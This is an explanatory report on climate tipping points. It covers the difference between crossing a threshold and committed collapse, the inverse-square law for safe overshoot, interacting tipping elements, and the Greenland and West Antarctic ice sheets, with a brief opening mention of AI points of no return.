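# Commitment and realization in climate tipping points and AI points of no return

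## Threshold, commitment and realization

Some large changes become unavoidable long before they happen. An ice sheet may pass the point at which cuts in emissions could still save it, look much as it did before, and then take many centuries to melt. The Australian ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes says in *Climate change and tipping points* that up to a millennium may pass between committing the climate to a change and seeing that change. Knowing that a catastrophe has become unavoidable therefore leaves open how long it will take to happen and whether that time is of any use.

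Writers on the risks of advanced AI, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, also describe a point of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a catastrophe. It is far less clear than it is for ice whether the harm would follow centuries, years or only hours later, and the length of the delay greatly affects what people should prepare for.

### Tipping elements, feedback and hysteresis

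Suppose someone is loading a rowing boat with stones. Up to a certain load, the boat only sits lower in the water. Then one more stone, weighing five kilos, lowers the side enough for small waves to slop over it. The water that comes in adds weight, so the boat settles further and the next waves bring in more. This is a positive feedback. In the *Annex VII Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, "positive" does not mean "good". It means that the feedback enhances the disturbance that set it off, while a negative feedback weakens it.

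If the loader takes the last five-kilo stone out at once, the boat rises and the waves stay out. If he waits until fifty kilos of water have come in, removing that stone does almost nothing, and he has to take out fifty-five kilos of stones to undo the effect of adding five. This is called hysteresis, which means that undoing a change takes a larger reduction in pressure than the increase that caused it. Once the water alone weighs more than the boat can carry, the boat will sink even if he throws out every stone, unless he can also bail out the water.

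A tipping element is a part of the Earth system, at least the size of a good part of a continent, that can shift to another state through its own feedbacks once something pushes it past a threshold. The threshold is the level of pressure, usually global warming, that will move the system to the other state if it lasts long enough. Hysteresis is common in tipping elements. According to *Extreme Events Contributing to Tipping Elements and Tipping Points*, systems that have tipped do not easily return under the conditions that tipped them, or they take much longer to recover than they took to tip.

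Tim Lenton and colleagues formalized the idea in 2008. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) restates their definition of a tipping point as a critical value, ρ_c, of a control parameter, beyond which a tiny perturbation produces a significant change in the state of the system, F, within a finite observation time, T. For the boat, the control parameter is the weight of stones, F is the height of the side above the water, and T is how long one watches. T is easy to overlook, but whether a change counts as significant can depend on it. An ice sheet in terminal decline may hardly seem to change over thirty years, but it disappears over a thousand. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a literature review, finds that two influential tipping-point studies distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred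 years from an "ethical" one of a thousand years or more. It also finds that nearly a fifth of the articles reviewed leave the meaning of irreversibility unspecified or unclear.

### Four dates and two intervals

A system crosses its threshold when the pressure rises above the critical level. Commitment, or the point of no return, comes when a stated set of interventions can no longer prevent the change. Realization is the period in which the change and its harms happen. People can still avert the change in the window between the threshold and commitment, but can only prepare for it during the delay between commitment and realization.

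The phrase "a stated set of interventions" is needed because the point of no return depends on which interventions are available. In the same boat with the same stones, the man with a bucket reaches that point later than the man without one, because he can bail out water. A claim that some loss is now committed is therefore incomplete unless it lists what people could have tried.

Realization usually happens over a period of time. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* estimates that the loss of Greenland's ice would raise the sea by more than seven metres over several hundred years to a millennium, but a harbour town would be in trouble before the full rise. So the delay after commitment ends with the first serious harm, even if completion is centuries off. Sometimes serious harm begins before commitment, while people could still stop the rest.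 There is then no delay, though the harm serves as a warning.

Transitions also differ greatly in speed. The same paper gives less than ten years as a possible transition time for the loss of Arctic summer sea ice. (The ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes doubts that this ice has a tipping point, since it will probably shrink in proportion to warming and return if the warming reverses.)

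The fourth date is recognition, when those able to act learn that commitment is near or past. It depends on instruments, theories and institutions as well as on the ice, and it can come before the threshold, inside the window, during the delay, or after the harm has begun. The ARC Centre says scientists do not know exactly how close the thresholds for the main climate tipping elements are, or even whether the world has already passed them. David Armstrong McKay, who led a 2022 reassessment of tipping elements, told McKenzie (2025), in *'Metaphors can grow legs'*, that Greenland's threshold lies somewhere between 0.8 and 3°C of warming. The world has already warmed by more than 0.8°C, so it may have crossed that threshold some time ago, and temperature readings alone would not show whether it had.

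A system close to some kinds of threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances because the forces that normally restore it have weakened. Researchers can look for this slowing in a record of measurements, even without a detailed physical model, to recognize the threshold earlier. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) ties the value of such a warning to its lead time, which determines which options for mitigation or adaptation remain. The ARC Centre notes that researchers have found early warning signs before several abrupt changes in the distant past, but that present warming is so much faster that nobody can yet tell whether those signs would help forecast the next one.

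### The tipping level and the point of no return

Climate scientists have separated the threshold from commitment since at least 2008. In *Target Atmospheric CO2*, Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2008) argued that atmospheric carbon dioxide, then at 385 parts per million, should come down to 350 or less. The world had already overshot this target, and returning to it would have made little sense if passing a dangerous level made its consequences unavoidable. So they defined two terms. The *tipping level* is the global climate forcing (the push on the planet's energy balance, mainly from greenhouse gases) that brings about a specific consequence if it is "long maintained". The *point of no return* is a climate state beyond which the consequence will follow even if the forcing falls.

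A tipping level is thus an amount of forcing, and a point of no return is a state of the system being forced. A system can pass its tipping level long before it reaches the point of no return, because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. This delay permits a temporary overshoot of the level, provided that the forcing drops back before irreversible change begins in the ice or the water. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) likewise allows that a system may overshoot its threshold without tipping; how far and for how long is a separate mathematical question. Hansen and colleagues gave no general limit, but they warned that an overshoot lasting centuries would let heat penetrate so deep into the ocean that recovery without dramatic effects, such as the disintegration of ice sheets, would become unlikely. Their scenario for forests and soils, combined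 with an end to uncaptured coal emissions, brought carbon dioxide back below 350 parts per million late this century, after about a hundred years above it.

They also thought the tipping level was much easier to estimate than the point of no return, because the Earth's past includes examples of what a given forcing does when it lasts. From ocean sediments they inferred that Antarctica froze over when carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million, give or take 100, and they concluded that a similar level, if it persisted, would push the planet back towards an ice-free state. The past is less helpful for estimating the point of no return, which depends on nonlinear dynamics, and the models of 2008 simulated slower changes in sea ice and ice streams than scientists were then observing. This is awkward for policymakers, who most need a date rather than the level of forcing that scientists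 can estimate best.

Common definitions of a tipping point do not set a timescale. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* defines it as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". The word "often" means that the reorganisation need not be abrupt or irreversible. The definition also doesn't specify how soon the reorganisation starts, how long it lasts, or whether quickly returning below the threshold would stop it. The IPCC does set a time limit for "abrupt climate change", which must take place over a few decades or less, so losing the Greenland ice sheet over a thousand years would not qualify. Armstrong McKay made a similar point to McKenzie, saying that such a loss is abrupt for an ice sheet but not for us. That is one reason he and many of his colleagues now define tipping by change that sustains itself, whatever its speed.

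Other definitions of a tipping point come closer to commitment. IPBES's *tipping point* entry, from a workshop the intergovernmental biodiversity panel held with the IPCC, requires that the system not return to its initial state even if the drivers of the change abate. Global Tipping Points (2023), a report on the whole field, says that change beyond a threshold becomes self-perpetuating, meaning that it continues even if the forcing goes away. Taken literally, this second definition leaves no time between crossing the threshold and commitment. A headline saying that a system "has passed its tipping point" could therefore mean either that warming has exceeded a level from which there may still be a way back, or that no way back remains.

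### Committed warming and committed ice loss

"Commitment" has a second use in climate science, which causes much confusion. The IPCC defines climate change commitment as the unavoidable future change caused by inertia in geophysical and socio-economic systems, and lists several kinds, which differ in what they assume about human actions.

The constant composition commitment is the change still to come if the atmosphere's composition stayed fixed. Owen (2023), in *Climate tipping points could be triggered by 'committed warming'*, compares it to the hot water still in the pipe after a tap is turned from hot to cold. In the study by Jesse Abrams and colleagues that she summarises, holding the forcing at its present level gives an 83% chance of exceeding 1.5°C of warming and a 55% chance of exceeding 2°C. The 2°C of further warming that Hansen and colleagues found "in the pipeline" was also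 a constant composition commitment. They attributed about 0.6°C of it to slow ocean warming and 1.4°C to slower changes in ice and vegetation.

The zero emissions commitment is the change in temperature that would follow if people stopped emitting altogether. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023) describes two opposing effects that roughly cancel. Once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, oceans and land keep absorbing some of the gas, which lowers its concentration and cools the surface. Meanwhile, the ocean takes up less and less heat, which warms the surface. The IPCC's best estimate is no further change. For emissions that had produced about 2°C of warming, it gives a probability above 66% that the change after fifty years would be smaller than 0.3°C in either direction. In the largest model comparison, which covered eighteen models, results for the same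 case ranged from 0.36°C of cooling to 0.29°C of warming. The IPCC has low confidence in whether the change would be warming or cooling, and it did not assess longer periods.

These answers differ mostly because they are based on different lists of interventions. Keeping the atmosphere's composition constant means continuing to emit about as much as oceans and land absorb, so a world that stops emitting can avoid much of the warming "in the pipeline".

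Even if the zero emissions commitment is exactly zero, for centuries to millennia the deep ocean will keep warming and expanding, which raises sea level, and ice sheets will keep adjusting to past warming. Surface temperature would also hold steady rather than fall. If it stays above an ice sheet's threshold, the pressure is "long maintained" in Hansen's sense, and the system may reach commitment without further emissions.

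### An invented case

Suppose a large ice cap can survive indefinitely at 1.5°C of global warming, but no higher. Warming passes 1.5°C in 2030. As the ice cap's surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. If nothing changes, by 2085 the surface will have sunk so low that a return to 1.5°C would no longer save the ice cap.

The intervention is the strongest programme of emission cuts and carbon removal that governments could manage, and it needs fifteen years to bring the temperature back below 1.5°C. It must therefore begin by 2070, which is the date of commitment. After that, the ice could still recover until 2085, but nobody could cool the planet in time. A programme that worked in five years would move commitment to 2080.

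The first serious harm comes in 2150, when the sea enters the streets of a port. The last of the ice melts in 2900. The window before commitment lasts 40 years, the delay between commitment and the first serious harm lasts 80 years, and realization takes 750 years.

What people can do with those years depends on when they find out:

| Recognition | Years left to start preventing the loss | Years left before the port floods |
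|---|---|---|
| 2050, from a forecast | 20 | 100 |
| 2085, from a survey of the ice | 0 | 65 |
| 2150, from the flood | 0 | 0 |

The 2085 survey comes too late to save the ice, but it is still useful because sixty-five years is enough time to build sea walls or move the port, and to stop building new houses in areas that will flood. If the port instead flooded a month after commitment, still in 2070, the 2050 forecast would be just as useful for prevention, since it would still leave twenty years to begin the programme. But the 2085 survey would come fifteen years after the flood, too late to help save either the ice or the port. People would have to rely on a forecast to protect the port.

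## How long a climate threshold can be exceeded before collapse is committed

The invented ice cap could spend 55 years above its threshold and still recover if the temperature then fell. For a large class of systems, mathematicians can calculate the length of this window from how far the pressure rises above the threshold and how quickly the system responds. The result is fairly reassuring for ice sheets and much less so for faster systems, and in both cases it assumes that someone can bring the pressure back down.

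### The valley and the ridge

Suppose a ball sits in a valley filled with thick syrup, with a ridge to the right and a long drop beyond it. The syrup slows the ball so much that its speed depends only on the slope beneath it. After a small push, the ball rolls back to the valley floor, which is a stable state. The ball could also balance on top of the ridge, but the slightest push would send it down either side, so the ridge top is an unstable state.

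Rising pressure lifts the valley floor, lowers the ridge and brings the two closer together. At the threshold they merge and vanish, leaving a continuous slope down to the right. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation, and it is the most common model of a tipping point. The ball starts to roll, but very slowly at first, because the ground where the valley used to be is still almost flat.

If the pressure falls again, the valley and the ridge reappear. A ball still to the left of the new ridge rolls back into the valley. A ball that has already passed the ridge keeps going, even though the pressure is now below the threshold. Collapse is therefore committed once the ball has gone so far that people can no longer bring back a ridge in front of it by lowering the pressure.

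### The inverse-square law

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how large and how long an exceedance can be before the ball goes over. The simplest version of their argument needs one equation:

τ dx/dt = x² + μ(t)

Here x is the ball's position and dx/dt is its speed. The pressure, μ, is measured from the threshold, so it is negative below and positive above. The system's timescale is τ, and a larger τ means a slower system.

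When μ is −1, the speed is zero at x = −1 and x = +1. Just to the right of −1, x² is less than 1, so the speed is negative and the ball rolls back, which makes x = −1 the valley floor. Just to the right of +1, x² is more than 1, so the ball rolls away, which makes x = +1 the ridge. As μ rises to zero, the two points move toward each other and merge at x = 0. Once μ is positive, the speed is always positive, so the ball can only move right.

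Now let the pressure rise to a peak and come down again:

μ(t) = R − κt²

Here t is time relative to the peak, R is how far the pressure exceeds the threshold at the peak, and κ sets how sharply the pressure turns around. The pressure is above the threshold from t = −√(R/κ) to t = +√(R/κ), so the time above it is tₑ = 2√(R/κ).

A single borderline path separates the paths that fall back from those that run away. It is the straight line x = √κ·t. Its speed is √κ, so the left side of the equation is τ√κ. On the right side, x² equals κt², which cancels the −κt² in the pressure and leaves R. The line is therefore a solution exactly when R = τ√κ. It runs close to the valley floor long before the peak and close to the ridge long afterwards. With a slightly lower peak the ball would roll back, and with a slightly higher one it would go over.

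It remains to replace κ, which nobody can observe directly, with the time above the threshold. Since tₑ = 2√(R/κ), √κ equals 2√R/tₑ. Putting this into R = τ√κ and squaring gives

R·tₑ² = 4τ²

The system avoids tipping as long as R·tₑ² stays below 4τ².

For example, at R = 1 (R has no units, so this does not mean 1°C), a system with a timescale of 100 years can spend up to 200 years above its threshold, while a system with a timescale of one year can spend only two. If the peak is four times as high, these limits halve to 100 years and one year.

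The borderline case also shows why returning to the threshold may not be enough to prevent collapse. With τ = 100 years and R = 1, the ball is at x = −1 when the pressure first crosses the threshold, at 0 when the pressure peaks a century later, and at +1 when the pressure returns to the threshold a century after that. If the pressure then stopped falling, μ would stay at zero, x² would still be positive, and the ball would run away. The law assumes that the pressure keeps falling. If a government used nearly all of the permitted time and then held the temperature at the threshold, the system would still collapse.

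For real systems, Ritchie and colleagues replace τ with a quantity d, which one can estimate from observations. It is the square of the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances, divided by the remaining distance to the threshold, with both measured close to the threshold. The condition becomes d·R·tₑ² ≤ 16. (In the equation above, d is 4/τ², which gives the same answer as before.)

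The paper applies the law to a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land is warmer than the ocean, which draws in moist winds. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which strengthens the winds. Haze weakens this feedback by reflecting sunlight. In the model, the monsoon shuts down if the reflected share of sunlight stays above about 0.53, compared with 0.47 today. The share can stay above this threshold for about 30 years without a shutdown if it peaks 0.005 above it, but for only about 15 years if it peaks 0.02 above it. Quadrupling the exceedance halves the safe time, as the law predicts. The paper presents these figures as an illustration, not as a guide to policy, because the model is so simple.

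The law is an approximation that works best when the exceedance is small and slow and the pressure follows roughly a parabola. It also leaves out random disturbances, such as a run of unusually dry years. When Ritchie and colleagues added these to the model, the monsoon could shut down even if the haze never reached the threshold. The model then gives only a probability of tipping, which grows with the height and length of the exceedance.

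### Time above 1.5°C

Global warming is the main pressure on most tipping elements. In *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) applied the theory to simple models of several elements, with warming that peaks and then returns to 1.5°C. They argued that, because of high rates of warming, the world will almost inevitably exceed some low thresholds, but that this need not commit it to the corresponding collapses, particularly the slow ones.

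In *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) then calculated how many elements would tip for different peak temperatures and different lengths of time above 1.5°C, using each element's threshold and timescale from the 2022 reassessment that Armstrong McKay led.

If warming stabilises at 2°C, the most likely result is that four to seven elements eventually tip. If it peaks at 2°C but stays above 1.5°C for only 100 years, the number falls to two to four. The difference is larger at 3°C, where stabilisation tips eight to eleven elements and a 100-year overshoot most likely tips four. If warming peaks below 2.5°C and stays above 1.5°C for less than 30 years, it may be possible to avoid tipping any of them.

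This last result, for 30-year overshoots, is weaker than the others because it uses only the central estimates of the thresholds and timescales. The ranges for 100-year overshoots allow for uncertainty in both. An element with a lower threshold or a quicker response than the central estimate could still tip.

The elements behind these averages also differ widely. The slowest do not tip until temperatures have been above 1.5°C for nearly 1,000 years (more than 10,000 for Greenland's ice), even though some of them have the lowest thresholds. The fastest, such as coral reefs, survive only if the overshoot is small and lasts no more than a few decades.

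The calculation assumes that every threshold is a fold, that warming rises and falls symmetrically, and that elements do not affect one another. The symmetry assumption is probably the least worrying, since in the 2021 work the theory also agreed well with more realistic, asymmetric paths. Some thresholds may already include effects of other elements, but the model cannot represent one collapse setting off another.

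### Elements that push one another

A tipping element that collapses can put pressure on other tipping elements. The Atlantic overturning circulation, for example, carries warm water north and affects where tropical rain falls. If its collapse dried out the Amazon, part of the pressure on the forest would come from the ocean, and cutting emissions would not quickly remove that part.

*A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the inverse-square law to a slow element that pushes a fast one. In its model of the Atlantic and the Amazon, a weaker ocean circulation brings less rain to the forest. As the circulation collapses, it briefly drops below its final strength and then partly recovers, so the forest has a temporary shortage of rain. If the strength of the link between the two is 0.50, the forest never crosses its threshold.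 At 0.57 it crosses and recovers, and at 0.62 it turns into savanna. The plausible strengths run from 0 to 0.88, so the forest can overshoot safely only in a narrow band of that range. The paper's formula was too optimistic when the Atlantic circulation collapsed faster, because the dip in the circulation is too lopsided to resemble a parabola.

The speed of the first collapse can matter as much as its size. Sinet and colleagues also modelled Greenland meltwater entering the Atlantic. With their best estimates, the Atlantic circulation stays below its threshold. If the ice sheet took about 1,810 to 2,355 years to collapse, the circulation would cross the threshold and recover, but a faster collapse would tip it.

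These models have two elements and a one-way link. In *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024), Möller, Högner and colleagues used four elements that can push each other towards or away from tipping: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon. Each element has a fold, as in the equation above. The link strengths come from a survey of experts and are very uncertain, so the team ran the model with 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and links. They ran each combination for nine possible temperature paths in each of ten scenarios, a total of 990,000 simulations.

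In one scenario, governments follow the policies of 2020 until 2100, warming peaks at about 3.3°C, and the temperature later returns to 1.5°C. This gives a 45% chance, with a range of 23% to 71%, that at least one of the four elements tips by 2300. In scenarios that peak near 1.7°C and are back below 1.5°C by 2100, the median is 2% and the upper end is 10%. So a quick return greatly reduces the risk, as Ritchie and colleagues also found without including interactions between tipping elements. Each further tenth of a degree of peak warming adds about 1 to 1.5 percentage points of risk when the peak is below 2°C, but more than 3 points when it is above 2.5°C.

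The Atlantic circulation and the Amazon account for most of the risk by 2300, because they can tip within decades or a few centuries. An element counts as tipped in the model only when it is past the midpoint between its two states, so an ice sheet already committed to collapse in 2300 might not yet count. After 50,000 years the risk in the 2020-policies scenario is 76%.

The overshoot accounts for only part of that risk. Even in a scenario that stabilises at 1.5°C without overshoot, the long-term risk is above 50%, mainly because the ice sheets' thresholds may lie well below 1.5°C. Möller and colleagues conclude that warming must eventually return to below 1°C to keep the long-term risk low.

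The 45% is an average over every strength of interaction, including none, so it does not measure how much interactions add. The authors think their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because the model leaves out carbon released by a dying forest or thawing permafrost, and tipping caused by the speed of warming.

### Bringing the temperature back down

All these calculations assume a temperature path and estimate its effects, without testing whether people could produce it. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox point out that some of their paths would be implausible even with technology for removing carbon dioxide, and they leave the limits of feasibility to others.

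Stopping emissions would roughly hold the temperature steady, so lowering it substantially would require something more, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024) estimated how much removal might be needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100. They used an emissions path that reaches net-zero carbon dioxide around 2060, with warming expected to peak close to 1.5°C. They ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each with a different but plausible response to emissions. Many versions required no net removal, but a quarter required more than 400 billion tonnes, or over 10 billion tonnes a year after 2060. Methods other than planting forests currently remove about 2 million tonnes a year, a five-thousandth of that yearly rate.

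The speed of cooling is also a problem. According to Schleussner and colleagues, reaching and keeping net-zero emissions of all greenhouse gases would cool the planet by about 0.03 to 0.04°C per decade. At that rate, going from 2°C to 1.5°C takes between 125 and 170 years, so the descent alone would last longer than the whole 100-year overshoot. On a symmetric path, half of the time above 1.5°C is available for cooling, which gives these average rates:

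| Peak warming | Time above 1.5°C | Elements likely to tip | Cooling needed per decade after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 100 years | 2 to 4 | 0.1°C |
| 3°C | 100 years | 4 | 0.3°C |
| 2.5°C | 30 years | possibly none | 0.67°C |

Even the gentlest of these is about three times as fast as the cooling that Schleussner and colleagues expect from net-zero greenhouse gases. The last is around twenty times as fast. (A 30-year overshoot with a peak of 1.6°C would need only 0.07°C per decade, so the most favourable outcomes are easiest to reach by keeping the peak low.)

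This does not undermine the law for slow elements, because an extra century above the threshold has little effect on a system that takes thousands of years to respond. But it leaves a fast element with a threshold near 1.5°C little protection once the peak is well above that level.

Some harms also grow with the length of an overshoot, even if no tipping point is crossed. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres to sea-level rise by 2300, on top of the roughly 80 centimetres expected without an overshoot.

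### What the law needs

The inverse-square law requires a pressure that can be measured on the same scale as the threshold, since R is the distance between them. Global temperature is only a rough measure of that pressure. Möller and colleagues note that the Atlantic circulation may respond mainly to how fast fresh water enters the ocean, and the Amazon to its supply of moisture. They converted both into degrees of warming to treat all four elements alike. The thresholds are also uncertain, and if one is half a degree lower than expected, R is half a degree larger.

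The permitted time above the threshold also grows in proportion to the system's timescale. For the Atlantic circulation, Möller and colleagues use a range of 15 to 300 years, so for the same exceedance the longest estimate allows twenty times as long as the shortest. Observations can narrow this range if the system is already near its threshold. The system then recovers more slowly from disturbances, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber show how to estimate d from this resemblance, but their method also requires the distance to the threshold.

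Finally, someone must be able to reduce the pressure before the permitted time runs out. The monsoon is a relatively hopeful case, because the haze over India is regional pollution and could be reduced without a worldwide agreement. For global warming, the necessary cooling depends on almost every large emitter and on removing carbon dioxide at a scale nobody has yet achieved.

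## The West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets

Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about seven metres, and Antarctica enough for another 58. At present levels of warming, Greenland and West Antarctica are the main concern. Both respond so slowly that the world may be able to exceed their thresholds for centuries without losing the ice sheets, but this also makes it hard to tell when it is too late to save them.

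### Greenland's sinking surface

Air cools by roughly 0.6°C for every hundred metres of height. The Greenland ice sheet is up to three kilometres thick, so the middle of its surface lies in much colder air than the coast. If warming melts the surface faster than snow rebuilds it, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts even faster. Once it has sunk by 500 metres, the air just above it is about 3°C warmer than before, even if the rest of the planet has not warmed further. Reversing the original warming may then not be enough to stop the melting.

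Melting also darkens the surface by exposing bare ice, which reflects less sunlight than snow. Sellevold and Vizcaíno (2020), in *Global Warming Threshold and Mechanisms for Accelerated Greenland Ice Sheet Surface Mass Loss*, simulated a rise in carbon dioxide to four times its pre-industrial level. Once global warming passed 2.7°C, the melting area spread faster, and six years later the surface was losing more ice to melting than it gained from snow.

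The rock underneath has the opposite effect. It sags under the weight of the ice, and as the ice melts, the rock slowly rises and lifts the remaining surface into colder air. In one simulation in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023), with summers in Greenland 2°C warmer than today, the ice sheet lost 40% of its volume and then grew back to about 75% of its present size.

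Bochow and colleagues used two independent ice-sheet models to find out how long Greenland could stay too warm. In the models, if the temperature never came down, the ice sheet collapsed at a threshold between 1.7 and 2.3°C of global warming. This range is well within the 0.8 to 3°C that Armstrong McKay gave, and slightly above the 1.6°C that *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* took as the most likely value.

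The team then let the temperature peak in 2100 and fall until 2200. The height of the peak made almost no difference to whether the ice sheet survived. Even after 6°C or more of global warming, it survived if the temperature was back at 1.5°C or lower by 2200, and its long-term contribution to sea level stayed below a metre. If the temperature settled above the threshold instead, the ice sheet eventually disappeared.

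An ice sheet can have a low threshold and still have a very long window before commitment, because the window depends on how much ice there is and how quickly it is lost, as well as on where the threshold lies. A large reservoir that leaks slightly faster than the rain refills it will eventually empty, but if the leak is mended in the first few decades, hardly any water will have been lost. Greenland holds enough ice to raise sea level by seven metres. Losing it all would take 7,000 years at one millimetre a year, or 2,500 years at the 2.8 millimetres a year that Sellevold and Vizcaíno found at the end of their simulation. These figures are not forecasts, because feedbacks speed up the loss. The inverse-square law also implies that any slow system can combine a low threshold with a very long window.

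However, saving the ice sheet does not necessarily save the coast. In another set of simulations, Bochow and colleagues brought global warming back down to 0.5°C, but took much longer over it:

| Time taken to cool after 2100 | Highest sea-level rise from Greenland along the way |
|---|---|
| Less than 500 years | About 0.5 metres |
| 1,000 years | Up to 1.25 metres |
| 10,000 years | Up to 7 metres |

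In every one of these runs, a return to 0.5°C eventually brought the ice back to nearly its present volume. By the definition of commitment used so far, the permanent loss of Greenland's ice was therefore never committed in these runs, although coastal cities could have spent thousands of years under water before the ice regrew. A smaller reduction in temperature might not bring the ice back. In one of the two models, an ice sheet that had vanished completely did not regrow even at temperatures about half a degree below the threshold.

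The cooling in the most reassuring runs is also much faster than any now expected. Temperatures fall from 6°C to 1.5°C in a century, or 0.45°C per decade, which is more than ten times the rate that Schleussner and colleagues expect from net-zero greenhouse gas emissions. Much less cooling would be needed if warming peaked just above the threshold.

### West Antarctica's deepening bed

Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground far below sea level and stays there only because it is too thick to float. The grounding line is where the ice begins to float. Beyond it, the floating ice, or ice shelf, rubs against the sides of its bay and high points on the sea floor. This friction holds back the glaciers behind the shelf.

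Retreat starts when warm deep ocean water melts the ice shelf from below. A thinner shelf holds the glaciers back less, so they flow faster and stretch thinner. Ice that was barely heavy enough to rest on the seabed then floats, and the grounding line moves inland.

What happens next depends on the slope of the bed. Ice floats when it is thinner than about 1.12 times the depth of the water, so where the grounding line sits on a bed 500 metres below sea level, the ice is about 560 metres thick. If the line retreats to where the bed is 1,000 metres below sea level, the ice there is about 1,120 metres thick. Twice as much ice then crosses each metre of the line at the same speed, and thicker ice usually flows faster. With more ice leaving and a smaller area collecting snow, the ice sheet thins and the line retreats again. On a bed that rises inland, retreat would bring the line to thinner ice,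 and the loss would slow.

This process, called marine ice sheet instability, can still stop. Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020), in *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, point out that a grounding line can be stable even on a bed that deepens inland if the ice shelf in front of it pushes back hard enough. The bed also rises as the ice thins, which makes the water at the grounding line shallower and can slow the outflow.

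### How close the threshold is

Satellites and other instruments have recorded Antarctica's ice gains and losses for only about 40 years, but the ice sheet responds over centuries to millennia. Chandler, Langebroek and colleagues (2025), in *Antarctic Ice Sheet tipping in the last 800,000 years warns of future ice loss*, therefore simulated the ice sheet through the last eight cycles of ice ages and warm periods. From many points in this simulation, they held the climate constant and ran the model until the ice sheet stopped changing.

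The simulations were meant to distinguish a tipping point from a slow response. An ice sheet that only responds slowly will settle at the same size for a given temperature, whether it was growing or shrinking beforehand. In the warmer cycles, however, the simulated ice sheet could settle either with or without its western part at the same ocean temperature.

In the model, the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed once the ocean was between 0 and 0.25°C warmer than today, which eventually raised the sea by more than four metres. The ice sheet grew back only when the ocean was 1.25 to 1.5°C colder than today, and the regrowth typically took over 10,000 years. But the ice could stay in place for up to 2,000 years after the ocean crossed the threshold for collapse. The model produced a safe overshoot in one warm period a little over 200,000 years ago, when the ocean crossed the threshold but cooled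 again before the ice sheet collapsed.

Chandler and colleagues think the present resembles that period. In two of their three versions of the model, today's ocean is already warm enough for collapse but has not been that warm for long enough. In the third, collapse requires less than 0.25°C of further ocean warming, which they consider likely within 50 years even without further carbon emissions.

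Reconstructions show that the sea was several metres higher than today in the last warm period, about 125,000 years ago, so the team chose model settings that gave a smaller Antarctic ice sheet at that time. The simulated collapse in that period is therefore not independent evidence that one happened. The DNA of Antarctic octopuses supports a full collapse, but sea salt in an ice core suggests that one of the large western ice shelves survived. The threshold is better supported, because the model put it at nearly the same temperature in every warm period, even though those periods differed greatly in length and warmth.

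Ricarda Winkelmann, a co-author of that study, led another that divides Antarctica into 18 drainage basins, each of which collects snow and carries the ice to the sea. *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), describes the work. The researchers simulated global warming in steps and mapped how much ice each basin lost in the long run. Some basins shrank gradually, while others had a tipping point. The loss of one basin could also destabilise its neighbours.

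The thresholds are lowest in the Amundsen Sea basin, which includes the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers, and in the Ronne basin. Both may already be past their tipping points at today's warming of about 1.3°C. Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson (2026), in *Different Regions of Antarctica Have Distinct Tipping Points for Irreversible Ice Loss*, summarise what is at stake in each region:

| Region | Global warming | Long-term sea-level rise |
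|---|---|---|
| West Antarctica | 1 to 2°C | About 2 metres |
| East Antarctica | 2 to 5°C | Up to 5 metres |
| East Antarctica | Above 6°C | More than 26 metres |

About half of West Antarctica's two metres would come from the Amundsen Sea region, which could lose some 70% of its ice.

PIK says that about 40% of the ice in West Antarctica "may already be committed to long-term loss". In this report's terms, that is a statement about thresholds, because the simulations map what eventually disappears if the warming lasts. They do not show whether the ice would survive if the temperature fell in time. Winkelmann's team and Chandler's used the same ice-sheet model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent models.

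Even one basin may not have a single threshold temperature. *The impact of Earth structure on Antarctic ice sheet tipping thresholds* (Wullenweber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) found that rapid warming can cause abrupt retreat at lower temperatures than slow warming does. The bedrock takes time to rise, and the ice may retreat before it does.

### Whether the loss is already committed

Northumbria University's *Increased West Antarctic Ice Sheet melting is unavoidable, say scientists* announced a 2023 study in which Kaitlin Naughten, Paul Holland and Jan De Rydt simulated the Amundsen Sea up to 2100. In their simulations, even if global warming stopped at 1.5°C, the water reaching the ice shelves would warm about three times as fast as it did in the twentieth century. The trend was statistically the same if warming stopped at 2°C or if emissions followed an intermediate path. Only an extreme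 fossil-fuel scenario differed, and only from about 2045.

People therefore have little control over the pressure on the ice for several decades. The study did not show how much ice would be lost as a result, because its model kept the shape of the ice fixed. In the 1.5°C scenario, the water temperature began to level off towards the end of the century, so emission cuts may matter much more after 2100 than before.

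Van Den Akker, Lipscomb and colleagues (2025) modelled the West Antarctic ice sheet in *Present-day mass loss rates are a precursor for West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapse*. Many simulations start with an ice sheet in balance, but theirs started with the thinning that satellites observe today. They held the ocean's heat at its present level. The Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers collapsed in every run, and the sea rose by at least a metre. The fast phase of the collapse typically began only after 500 to 2,000 years of slow retreat.

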